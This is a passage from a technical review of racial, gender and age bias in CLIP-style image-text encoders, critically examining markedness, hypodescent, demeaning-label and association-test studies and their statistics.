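| Women | 6.6% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

The racial pattern appears in all three sets. Its presence in CausalFace is the best evidence that it comes from the faces and not from differences in how people photograph each group.

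The gender pattern is much less stable. CLIP chose "person" more often for men in UTKFace, more often for women in CausalFace, and never for either in FairFace. The FairFace result is hard to reconcile with the 26.7% that Wolfe and Caliskan found for men in the same collection. Hausladen and colleagues left out anyone under 20 and used several sentence templates, which may account for part of the difference. This test therefore provides good evidence of a White default in CLIP but only weak evidence of a male one.

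Newer models do show a male default on a different kind of test. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that take in pictures and produce text. When the input left a person's gender unclear, the models output "male" even for occupations held mostly by women, although their internal representations contained a female signal. The same models did not assign a gender when asked openly about the figure. Why the error always goes towards men is still unknown.

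### What a win for "person" measures

These win rates don't necessarily show that White faces fit the word "person" best. Wolfe and Caliskan come close to that reading when they suggest that CLIP represents being White, male and between 20 and 59 as more central to the concept of a person.

The similarity scores themselves do not show white men as the default. In CausalFace, Hausladen and colleagues found that Asian women's faces were closest to "a photo of a person" and Black men's faces were furthest away. Asian faces are still marked as Asian, rather than as simply a person, because "Asian person" matches them even more closely.

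Two invented faces show how this can happen:

| | Similarity to "person" | Similarity to the group's own label | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| White face | 0.240 | 0.239 | "person" |
| Asian face | 0.250 | 0.290 | "Asian person" |

The Asian face matches "person" better than the White face does, but only the White face counts as unmarked, because the test measures how much the racial word adds to the score. Here, "Asian" adds 0.040 and "White" adds nothing. The shares of around 50% for White faces fit this reading. If "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a White person" score almost the same for a White face, which one scores higher is close to chance.

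### Self-similarity: attention to race, or similar photographs?

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of pictures in a group:

$$s(G) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(i,j)$$

The measure is 0.6 for three pictures whose pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. It uses no text, so it applies to the image network alone.

White faces have the lowest self-similarity of the seven racial groups. Men score 0.566 and women 0.592. Babies up to two score 0.692, people between 20 and 59 about 0.574, and people over 70 score 0.623. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret a high score as a sign that CLIP emphasizes the trait the group shares. If CLIP's embeddings encode "Indian" strongly and "White" hardly at all, pictures of Indian people will cluster more tightly than pictures of White people.

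The formula can't tell this apart from other reasons for clustering. Because CLIP's embeddings have length one, self-similarity in a large group is almost exactly the squared length of the group's average embedding:

$$\lVert m \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)s(G)$$

Anything the pictures have in common, including lighting, pose, clothing and background, lengthens that average. Hausladen and colleagues found that changing the lighting altered CLIP's scores for traits such as "friendly" about as much as changing the age did. Photographs of babies may resemble each other for many reasons besides age. FairFace also drew its racial groups from different countries, so the photographs may vary more within some groups than within others.

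Wolfe and Caliskan's own results for narrower groups also count against reading self-similarity as a measure of attention to race. Black men in their twenties had a self-similarity of 0.600, slightly below the 0.613 for White men of the same age, and the order was the same for men in their thirties. On that reading, young Black men should have scored higher, because CLIP gives Black faces a racial label far more often than White ones. Black boys under three had the highest value of any group, 0.767, which suggests that age has a large effect. A fairer comparison would use matched faces, such as those in CausalFace, where the groups differ in little but race.

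### Faces halfway between two groups

Hypodescent, also called the one-drop rule, is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group among their ancestors. It has a long history in the United States, where it helped maintain slavery and segregation. Psychologists have shown that people still apply it to computer-blended faces.

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, ran a similar experiment on CLIP ViT-B/32, partly to follow up OpenAI's finding that CLIP labelled only 58.3% of White faces correctly. They used faces from the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised portraits of 597 American volunteers who stated their own race or ethnicity. An image generator turned the face of an Asian, Black or Latino volunteer into that of a White volunteer of the same gender, in steps of 5%. The team made 1,000 such series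 for each of six pairings and compared the face at every step with two labels, the minority group's and "White".

| CLIP chose the minority label when the face was | 75% minority | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–White women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black–White men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
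| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

An unbiased classifier would choose each label about half the time at the midpoint. For women, CLIP chose the minority label much more than half the time in all three pairings. For men, it favoured that label slightly in one pairing and not at all in the other two. The 1,000 series reuse the same volunteers' faces, so a figure as close to half as 53.8% is weak evidence of bias. Psychologists have found the opposite pattern in people, who show stronger hypodescent for men's faces. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that captions focus on women's looks, which could make CLIP more sensitive to their features.

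The "midpoint" face is halfway between two sets of numbers inside the image generator, so it may not look half one group and half the other. The results also depend on offering only two labels. When the team added "mixed race" to the labels for the Black–White series of men, it had the highest average similarity of any label in the middle of the series. If CLIP were detecting a blend, similarity to "mixed race" should also have peaked in the middle, but it was higher towards the Black end.

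The most informative result is that the average similarity of the label "White" barely changed as faces in the Black–White male series went from Black to White. It stayed close to that of "person", while the similarity of "Black" fell steadily. CLIP therefore switched from "Black" to "White" where the similarity of "Black" dropped below that of "White", and a small change in either similarity would move that point. This explains CLIP's hypodescent more simply than a learned rule about ancestry would.

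Across the 21,000 pictures in each pairing, the correlation between the scores for "White" and "person" ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority labels and "person". Wolfe and colleagues conclude that White is CLIP's default race. A narrower conclusion is that adding the word "White" to "a photo of a person" hardly changes which images the text matches. This agrees with the linear-probe results, in which CLIP's image embeddings separated White faces from others well but the written label did not.

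### American identity

In a 2005 study by the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji, American participants paired American symbols with White faces more easily than with Asian ones, even though they said that all groups deserve equal treatment. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested for the same association in CLIP; SLIP, a variant with an extra training task for the image network; and BLIP, which can also write captions and answer questions. The faces again came from the Chicago Face Database, so all the photos were taken in the United States.

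One set of tests compared groups by effect size, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. In CLIP, White faces were closer than Asian faces to words such as "we" and "ourselves", as opposed to "they" and "themselves", with an effect size of 0.46. The gap between White and Latino faces was about the same, but there was none between White and Black faces. Asian and Latino faces were much closer than White faces to "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America", with effect sizes of 1.19 and 1.41.

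White faces were also further than Black faces, by 1.96, from a phrase about someone who "treats people of all races and backgrounds equally". Wolfe and Caliskan link this to Devos and Banaji's finding that Americans see White people as less egalitarian. But the phrase contains the word "races". If captions mention race mainly when the person isn't White, any text about race may be closer to faces from the other groups, regardless of its message about fairness.

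Another test ranked the portraits by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each US state. CLIP's results followed the states' populations quite closely, but contained more Black and Asian people than expected from the census. The researchers take this as a sign of bias, but the portraits came in equal numbers from four groups, so a ranking that ignored race would return 25% from each and make small groups look over-represented in most states.

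Three further tests looked at what systems produce. Two of them used BLIP, so they are not evidence about CLIP:

- **Question answering.** To "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latinos and 2.8% of Asian people. Asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian people.
- **Captioning.** BLIP's captions never mentioned the race of a White person. They mentioned it for up to 36.7% of Asian people and 18.3% of Black people, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the wording.
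- **Image generation.** Here CLIP guided an image generator called VQGAN, which started from each portrait and changed it to match the text "an American person". The skin on the forehead became lighter. At its peak, brightness had risen by 35% for Black people, 20.4% for Latinos, 15.7% for White people and 13% for Asian people. Later steps added American flags and long blonde hair.

The captions directly show markedness in a system's output. The image-generation result is less clear because White people's skin also became lighter, and by more than Asian people's, so the generator may lighten faces under many prompts. Dark skin also has more room to lighten. Running the same portraits with the text "a person" would show how much of the change comes from the word "American".

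### Do caption habits explain the default?

The main alternative to the view that CLIP treats White people as the default is that its training captions seldom call anyone White. Nobody outside OpenAI can check those captions, but studies of other image descriptions provide some evidence. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, estimated that the paid workers who captioned the COCO images mentioned race for 0.03% of people who looked White and 0.54% of people who looked Black. Of the captions that did call someone White, 26.9% also mentioned the race of a person who was not White. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk about Other People?*, asked workers to label portraits of people in the same pose and the same grey T-shirt, and found that what the workers chose to mention still often depended on the person's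 race and gender.

Rarity alone would not make "White" a weak label, though. With unlimited data, contrastive training leads to scores of the form

$$\tau\, s(x,t) = \log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

where *p(t | x)* is the chance that picture *x* has caption *t*, and *p(t)* is how common the caption is overall. A rare caption gets a high score if it appears with the right pictures.

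Suppose that 80% of the people in the training pictures are White and 20% are Black, and that caption writers seldom mention race but are always right when they do. "A White person" is then 1.25 times as common in captions of White people as in captions overall, and "a Black person" is five times as common in captions of Black people. At a scale factor of 100, adding "White" to "person" raises the text's similarity to a White face by about 0.002, while adding "Black" raises its similarity to a Black face by about 0.016. These numbers hardly change if writers mention both races equally often, so a White majority in the pictures is enough to make "White" nearly uninformative about White faces.

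This idealised case is not enough to explain the flat line in the face-morphing study. It implies that "White person" would never accompany a picture of a Black person alone, so the label's score should be far lower for Black faces than for White ones. But CLIP's score for "White" barely changed. That suggests the text network never properly learned the word as a description of people, as one would expect if the captions contained few examples, many of them from pictures that also show someone of another race. The use of "white" as a colour may add to the confusion, but "black" is also a colour and CLIP learned that label well. Caption habits therefore seem to be a large part of the cause, probably together with the number of White people in the pictures.

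This explains the default but does not make it harmless. Zhao and colleagues see the captions as a product of the belief that White is the norm, and an encoder can reproduce that norm just by learning from the captions. The practical effects are greatest when someone relies on the word "White", as in audits that use CLIP to count White people in a set of pictures.

CLIP's trouble with the word "White" cannot explain every result described as a White default. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023 that the image generator Stable Diffusion produces pictures that most resemble light-skinned Western men when given the prompt "a person". That prompt names no race, so the mix of people in the generator's training pictures is a more likely cause.

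## Demeaning labels: tests with crime-related and non-human categories

The best-known result on bias in CLIP comes from a test OpenAI ran for the 2021 paper that introduced the model. CLIP classified photographs of faces using labels for race and gender alongside labels such as "criminal" and "gorilla". A photograph of a face contains no evidence that someone is a thief, and everyone in the photographs is human, so any crime-related or non-human label counted as an error. The researchers wanted to know whether these errors were more common for some groups than for others.

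### OpenAI's experiment

Radford and colleagues used 10,000 pictures from FairFace. They started with 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of FairFace's seven racial categories and two genders. They then added three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). CLIP compared each picture with all 21 labels and chose the best match. The table shows how often it chose a harmful one.

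| FairFace category | Crime-related | Non-human | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as it did faces from any other group. The confidence interval for that rate runs from 12.6% to 16.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces, at rates too close to rank.

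Summaries often leave out how the crime-related rates compared across groups. For example, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) correctly states that CLIP misclassified Black faces as "gorilla" or "thief", but does not mention that the crime-related rate was higher for three other groups than for Black faces.

Adding the crime-related and non-human rates gives nearly equal totals for Black, White and Indian faces. But the total gives "gorilla" and "thief" equal weight, which is hard to defend. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) trace the comparison of Black people to apes back centuries and describe how it was used to justify slavery and colonialism. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas".

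The rates also varied by gender and age. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. It did so for about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60. It also gave non-human labels most often to the youngest group, at 14%.

### How a forced choice can produce unequal rates

CLIP had to choose one of the 21 labels for every picture. Picture *i* therefore receives a harmful label whenever

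$$\max_{h} s(i,h) > \max_{k} s(i,k)$$

where *s* is cosine similarity, *h* runs over the seven harmful labels and *k* over the 14 ordinary ones. A group's rate can be high because its faces match the harmful labels well, or because they match the ordinary labels badly. Two invented faces show the second case:

| | Similarity to "criminal" | Similarity to the best ordinary label | CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
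| Face A | 0.240 | 0.250 | the ordinary label |
| Face B | 0.240 | 0.235 | "criminal" |

Both faces match "criminal" equally well, but CLIP misclassifies only face B, because its race label is a poor match.

Small differences of this kind can produce large gaps between groups. Suppose the ordinary label's lead over "criminal" follows a bell curve in every group, with a standard deviation of 0.010. If a group's average lead is 0.022, about 1.4% of its faces will be labelled "criminal". An average lead of 0.010 gives 16%, and one of 0.007 gives 24%. These leads are invented, but the resulting rates are close to the crime-related rates for East Asian, Black and White faces, respectively. A similar offset in the scores caused most of the male bias that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues found in eye crops.

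The 24.9% may arise because White faces match the word "White" poorly, as in the zero-shot and markedness tests. A label for a White man could then score lower than "criminal" even if White faces match "criminal" no better than other faces do.

Radford and colleagues report the final rates but not the similarities behind them, so this is still a hypothesis. One test would compare each group's average similarity to the crime-related labels with its average similarity to its own race labels. If the hypothesis is right, White faces will have a typical score for crime and a low score for their own label. A second test would replace the 14 ordinary labels with just "man" and "woman". The excess of crime-related labels on White faces should then disappear.

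A weak race label is unlikely to explain the other high rates, because CLIP nearly always preferred a racial label to "person" for Black and Indian faces in the markedness tests. If Black faces match "Black man" or "Black woman" well and CLIP still chooses a non-human label for one in seven of them, those faces probably match the non-human labels unusually well too, which would be an unwarranted association in the encoder itself. This evidence is indirect because the markedness tests used ViT-B/32, whereas Radford and colleagues generally used the higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14.

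### Adding the label "child"

Because young people had received so many harmful labels, Radford and colleagues added "child" to the list and ran the test again. The table shows the share of each age group that received a crime-related or non-human label.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
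| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding a label does not change how well a picture matches the existing ones, so the picture's assigned label changes only if the new one matches better. "Child" was therefore a better match than any of the harmful labels for nearly nine in ten of the young children who had received one. The original list described people only by race and gender, and if its labels used the words "man" and "woman", none of them suited a six-year-old.

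The new label lowered the rates for adults by at most 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues put the crime-related rate for people over 70 at 0%, so nearly all of the harmful labels for that group must have been non-human ones.

### Members of Congress and the choice of threshold

A classifier can return every label whose probability passes a threshold, instead of a single answer. Radford and colleagues tried this on the official photographs of members of Congress, using a list of 300 occupations and thresholds of 0.5% and 4%. CLIP had already identified every member's gender correctly.

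At a probability threshold of 4%, the highest-scoring labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". Lowering the threshold to 0.5% added labels such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

The probabilities for a picture add up to 100%, so at most 25 labels can reach 4%, while as many as 200 can reach 0.5%. If all 300 occupations matched a picture equally well, each would get 0.33%. The 0.5% threshold therefore admits labels that score only slightly above an even share, and the researchers found that label quality was worse at that threshold. But poor quality alone would not explain why the wrong jobs differ between women and men.

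A high threshold hides these associations without removing them from the encoder. If the top label has a probability of 60%, a label at 0.5% is only 0.048 behind it in cosine similarity, and one at 4% is 0.027 behind. A different list of labels, or a slightly different photograph, could raise either label above the threshold. Radford and colleagues say these low-probability labels raise the question of what "sufficiently" safe behaviour would be in a deployed system.

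Changing the threshold had a different effect on a second list of labels, taken from commercial image-recognition services. At a 4% threshold, CLIP attached "executive" and "military person" to men but not to women. It attached words for hair, such as "blonde" and "brown hair", more often to women.

At the 0.5% threshold, "executive" and "military person" appeared for both genders. The labels most typical of men were now about clothes, such as "suit" and "necktie", while the descriptive words CLIP used for women were still uncommon for men. The higher threshold therefore hid a gender difference with the first list but produced one with the second, so a developer can't assume that a stricter setting is fairer.

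### Do the rates measure the model or the label set?

One objection to the 2021 experiment is that its task was artificial and its rates, including the 14.4% and the 24.9%, depend mainly on the list of labels. Adding one word to the list removed most of the harmful labels for young children, and few real applications would offer both "Black woman" and "orangutan" as possible answers.

Like researchers, users of CLIP choose their own label sets. Radford and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses CLIP to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. That developer would be running much the same test as OpenAI, but on real customers and perhaps without checking the results by race.

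Neither argument shows how much of a gap between groups comes from the encoder. Labels that don't mention race make this easier to judge, because the alternatives are then the same for every group. If the rates still differ, either the encoder places the groups' pictures differently in relation to those labels or the photographs differ in some other way.

Ali and colleagues used two-way choices, such as "criminal" against "innocent person" and "gorilla" against "person". This avoids the problem of the weak "White" label, but some of the pairs are arbitrary, since pairing "murderer" with "witness" tests a different contrast from pairing it with "neighbour". For one dataset, they also dropped the choices on which CLIP showed no disparity, so that the average would not misrepresent the disparity, but leaving out these zeros makes the average larger.

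Birhane and colleagues kept OpenAI's seven harmful labels and added one harmless label, "human being". They tested one neutral-expression portrait of each person in the Chicago Face Database. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned "human being" to only 13.4% of the portraits and a harmful label to the rest, most often "suspicious person". It labelled 20.4% of Black men and 22.1% of Black women "criminal".

These figures probably overstate how often CLIP scores an insult above a natural description. People seldom caption a portrait "a human being", and "suspicious person" was the only label on the list that contained the everyday word "person". The portraits also have plain white backgrounds, like many police photographs. Repeating the test with "person" as the harmless label would show how much of the 87% comes from the wording.

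Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, offered more natural alternatives. Their neutral labels were "man", "woman" and "person", and their positive labels were the same words preceded by "honest". They tested five of OpenAI's encoders on 1,000 computer-generated faces and on 1,352 pictures of people cropped from COCO.

| Share given a crime-related label | Generated faces | The same faces with a red circle | COCO |
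|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 14.8% | 29.5% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2% | 62.9% | 23.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 28.6% |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 63.9% | 80.9% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 52.9% | 47.7% | 43.0% |

Every encoder had the same labels and faces, so the range from 14.8% to 63.9% must come from differences between the encoders. This is good evidence that the label set alone does not determine the rate. The figures are not broken down by group, so they are not evidence about race or gender.

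The middle column shows the results after the researchers drew a red circle on the picture. A circle contains no information about whether someone is honest, yet it raised the crime-related rate for all four Vision Transformers. The researchers suspect that some of the marked training pictures came from police footage or missing-person reports. Differences in how people photograph each group could affect the rates in a similar way, so a gap between groups in ordinary photographs does not necessarily come from their faces.

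Other tests start from a general list of labels instead of a list of insults. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) sorts the labels a classifier predicts into human, non-human and crime-related. For one of its datasets, it sets aside labels such as "dog", because a photograph of a person may also contain a dog.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a related test that used the 1,000 labels of ImageNet plus "people" and "face", and counted a prediction as harmful if most of the top five labels were harmful. By that measure, CLIP ViT-B/32 gave harmful predictions for 57.5% of cis women and 27.5% of cis men. BLIP2, an encoder that also learned to write captions, showed the opposite trend. In OpenAI's test, CLIP had given men more of the crime-related labels. Which gender is demeaned more therefore depends on the labels and the model.

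### Repetitions on newer encoders

*DataComp* (2023), which presents a competition in choosing training data for contrastive encoders, closely repeats OpenAI's experiment on two new models. The first learned from web images with blurred faces, and the second also learned from four outside datasets with visible faces. The researchers tested the crime-related and non-human labels separately, each time alongside the same 14 ordinary labels.

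The share of pictures given non-human labels fell to at most 0.1% in every FairFace group. Splitting the test can't explain the drop, because the same model would choose these labels at least as often with fewer competing labels. The drop must come from the models or from differences in the wording of the labels.

Crime-related labels were still common:

| FairFace category | Trained with blurred faces | With outside collections added |
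|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Latino | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 8.6% | 30.9% |

White faces had the highest rate with the first model and the lowest with the second. Southeast and East Asian faces, which had the lowest rates in OpenAI's test, had the highest with the second model. The order of the groups therefore varies between contrastive encoders, so the order found in one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

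These models also offer some support for the idea that poor race classification leads to more crime-related labels. On FairFace, the second model was worse at telling White faces from the rest (76.5% accuracy against 86.4%) and assigned crime-related labels more often (24% against 13%, averaged over the seven groups). On UTKFace, where the two models were equally accurate on race, their average crime-related rates were much closer, at 14% and 11%. With only two models, this could be a coincidence.

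Al Sahili and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP and several OpenCLIP models on about 10,000 FairFace pictures. The models gave 3% to 13% of the pictures a crime-related label and 1% or less a non-human label. The non-human rate rounded to 0% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, compared with 4.9% in the 2021 experiment. The released weights have not changed since then, so the difference probably comes from the labels and how the researchers scored them.

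They also report how unevenly the labels fall on two groups, using a measure called max skew. For a single label category, it equals

$$S = \frac{p_{\text{larger}}}{p_{\text{smaller}}} - 1$$

where the two *p*'s are the groups' rates. OpenAI's crime-related rates of 16.5% for men and 9.8% for women give a skew of 0.68, meaning that men received these labels 68% more often. A model can use harmful labels rarely and still distribute them very unevenly. The larger OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M gave crime-related labels to only 3% of the faces, but its gender skew was 2.18, so one gender received them about three times as often as the other. The ratio becomes unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero, which is a reason to read it alongside the overall rate.

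Neither *DataComp* nor Al Sahili and colleagues tested SigLIP or SigLIP 2, so their results don't show how often the encoders in many current systems would choose these labels.

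## Association tests: which groups lie closer to which ideas

Association tests measure whether one group's embeddings lie closer, on average, to a set of ideas than another group's do. They use the similarity scores themselves. A zero-shot classifier outputs only the highest-scoring label, so "criminal" counts the same whether it scored slightly or far above the other labels.

### From reaction times to cosine similarity

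The tests descend from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones. Another round swaps the pairing. Most people sort faster with the first pairing, which psychologists take as a sign that these people associate flowers with pleasantness. Researchers replace the flowers and insects with names or faces to study attitudes to social groups.

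In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to text by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns from the contexts in which words appear. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) found many of the same associations in text that the IAT had found in people. For example, words such as "brother" and "father" were closer to science words than their female counterparts (*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, 2022).

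The analogy between WEAT and the IAT is loose, because reaction times may reveal associations that people would deny, while text also contains opinions that writers state openly. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that WEAT therefore measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. The same objection applies to CLIP, which learned from captions.

### The effect size and the p-value

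The test needs four sets of embeddings. *X* and *Y* represent two groups, such as pictures of women and pictures of men. *A* and *B* represent two ideas, such as pleasant words and unpleasant words. For one embedding *w* from either group, the association score is its average similarity to *A* minus its average similarity to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

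The effect size *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups together:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

A positive *d* means that *X* leans towards *A* more than *Y* does. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the groups are the same size, *d* cannot exceed 2, because the gap between the groups also adds to the standard deviation.

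A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. Its statistic is the difference between the groups' total scores:

$$T(X,Y) = S(X) - S(Y), \qquad S(G) = \sum_{g\in G} s(g,A,B)$$

The researcher pools the two groups, splits them at random into new groups $X_i$ and $Y_i$ of the original sizes, and recalculates *T*. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger value than the real one:

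$$p = \Pr_i\,[\,T(X_i,Y_i) > T(X,Y)\,]$$

Eight pictures of women and eight of men can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. If 129 of these splits give a larger value than the original one, *p* is about 0.01. The shuffling changes only the groups, not *A* or *B*, so a low p-value does not show that another list of pleasant words would give the same result.

A simpler version tests a single concept *w* against two groups, *A* and *B*:

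$$d(w,A,B) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

Suppose *w* is the text "nurse", and its average similarity is 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02 across all the pictures, then

$$d = \frac{0.24 - 0.22}{0.02} = 1$$

That is a large effect, but the groups still overlap. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve and the groups are the same size, a randomly chosen picture of a woman will match "nurse" better than a randomly chosen picture of a man about 79% of the time.

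The single-concept version can't show whether the association is specific to nursing. Pictures of women might also match "doctor" better by 0.02, perhaps because they match any job title slightly better. The full test, with "nurse" as *A* and "doctor" as *B*, would then give a *d* of zero. If "doctor" matched both groups equally well, the full test would still show the difference for "nurse".

These formulas work the same way for embeddings of pictures and of text. Chandler May and colleagues extended the test to sentences in 2019, and Ryan Steed and Caliskan extended it to pictures in 2021. With CLIP, researchers can also run cross-modal tests, which compare pictures with words, as Wolfe and Caliskan did in their study of American identity.

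### Pleasant and unpleasant associations in 131 encoders

The largest comparison of CLIP models concerns valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 models, producing 3,406 effect sizes. The models include OpenAI's nine CLIP models and some trained on WebLI, the Google dataset used to train the original SigLIP. The table shows the average effect sizes and their standard deviations, alongside typical IAT results for people.

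| Groups compared | Positive score means more pleasant | CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | flowers | 1.34 ± 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Instruments and weapons | instruments | 1.49 ± 0.39 | 1.66 |
| Women and men | women | 0.36 ± 0.46 | 0.02 to 0.44 |
| European Americans and African Americans | European Americans | 0.25 ± 0.55 | 1.17 |
| Young and old people | young people | 0.01 ± 0.74 | 1.42 |

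Ghate and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the last two columns, because the two kinds of test differ. In total, 78.9% of the effect sizes had the same direction as in people, but this figure includes the tests on flowers and weapons, where almost any competent model should match human results. Results for social groups were much less consistent. If the race scores follow a bell curve, about a third of them are below zero, which would mean that African Americans were closer to the pleasant items in those cases.

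The gender result favours women, as results from human participants often do. This is consistent with the findings on occupations, since an encoder can place women closer to "joyful" and men closer to "executive". A valence score is therefore not a general measure of gender bias.

Averaging also hides differences between pictures and text. Ghate and colleagues ran each comparison in four ways: pictures only, text only, pictures of the groups against words for the ideas, and the reverse. When they compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the arrangement closest to zero-shot classification, the average race effect was negative. The age effect also changed direction, with older people more closely associated with pleasantness in pictures and younger people in text. The researchers suggest that the models may poorly represent the rare, old-fashioned names used in the text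 tests.

### Different associations in the image and text networks

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, ran six kinds of association test separately on the image and text networks of a CLIP model. In the image network, pictures of men were closer to career and pictures of women were closer to family. In the text network, the main effects were for race and for gender and science. The gender-science effect was large and went against the stereotype, with women closer to science and men closer to the liberal arts. The image network showed only a small, non-significant effect in the stereotypical direction.

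CLIP's training objective compares pictures with texts, but never directly compares two pictures or two texts. The image and text networks can therefore arrange their embeddings differently, as long as matching pairs still score highly.

The tests used different materials for the two networks, so some of the disagreement may come from the words and pictures chosen. Zhang and colleagues marked results as significant at p-values below 0.1, a lenient standard for a dozen tests. The age reversal appeared across Ghate's 131 models, so the difference is probably not peculiar to one model. The difference matters for systems that use only one of CLIP's two networks, such as chatbots that keep just the image network.

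### Why equal effect sizes can mean different things

A single effect size combines four averages, so different patterns can produce the same number. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) gives two examples from word embeddings. Instruments and weapons have an effect size of 1.53, with instruments closer to pleasant words and weapons closer to unpleasant ones. Young and old people's names have an effect size of 1.21, but both sets of names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, so the second result does not mean that the embeddings associate old people with unpleasantness.

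Their method, the Multilevel Embedding Association Test, reports the usual effect size *d*, a separate effect size for each group, and the average similarities used to calculate them. They applied it to the higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, comparing pictures of groups with words presented first alone and then inside the phrase "a picture that brings to mind".

| Groups and ideas | Wording | Overall *d* | First group alone | Second group alone |
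|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | word alone | 1.88 | 0.87 | −1.03 |
| White and Black people, pleasant and unpleasant | word alone | 1.05 | −1.27 | −1.40 |
| White and Black people, pleasant and unpleasant | phrase | −1.20 | −0.94 | −0.87 |
| Men and women, career and family | word alone | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| Men and women, career and family | phrase | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.09 |

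The model appears to favour White people strongly when tested with single words, and Black people just as strongly when tested with the phrase. Both results were statistically significant. The separate scores are more stable, with pictures of both groups closer to the unpleasant words under either wording. These results and the negative average in Ghate's study are good reason to distrust any simple claim that CLIP finds Black faces less pleasant than White ones.

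Men and women were both closer to career words than to family words. The positive *d* means only that this difference was larger for men, and the effect was no longer significant once the researchers added the phrase.

A large effect size can also come from a very small difference in the raw similarities. With single words, White people had an average similarity of 0.16 to pleasant words and 0.18 to unpleasant ones, while Black people had 0.14 and 0.16. Both groups were closer to the unpleasant words by 0.02, so the difference between the groups that produced an effect size of 1.05 is too small to show at two decimal places.

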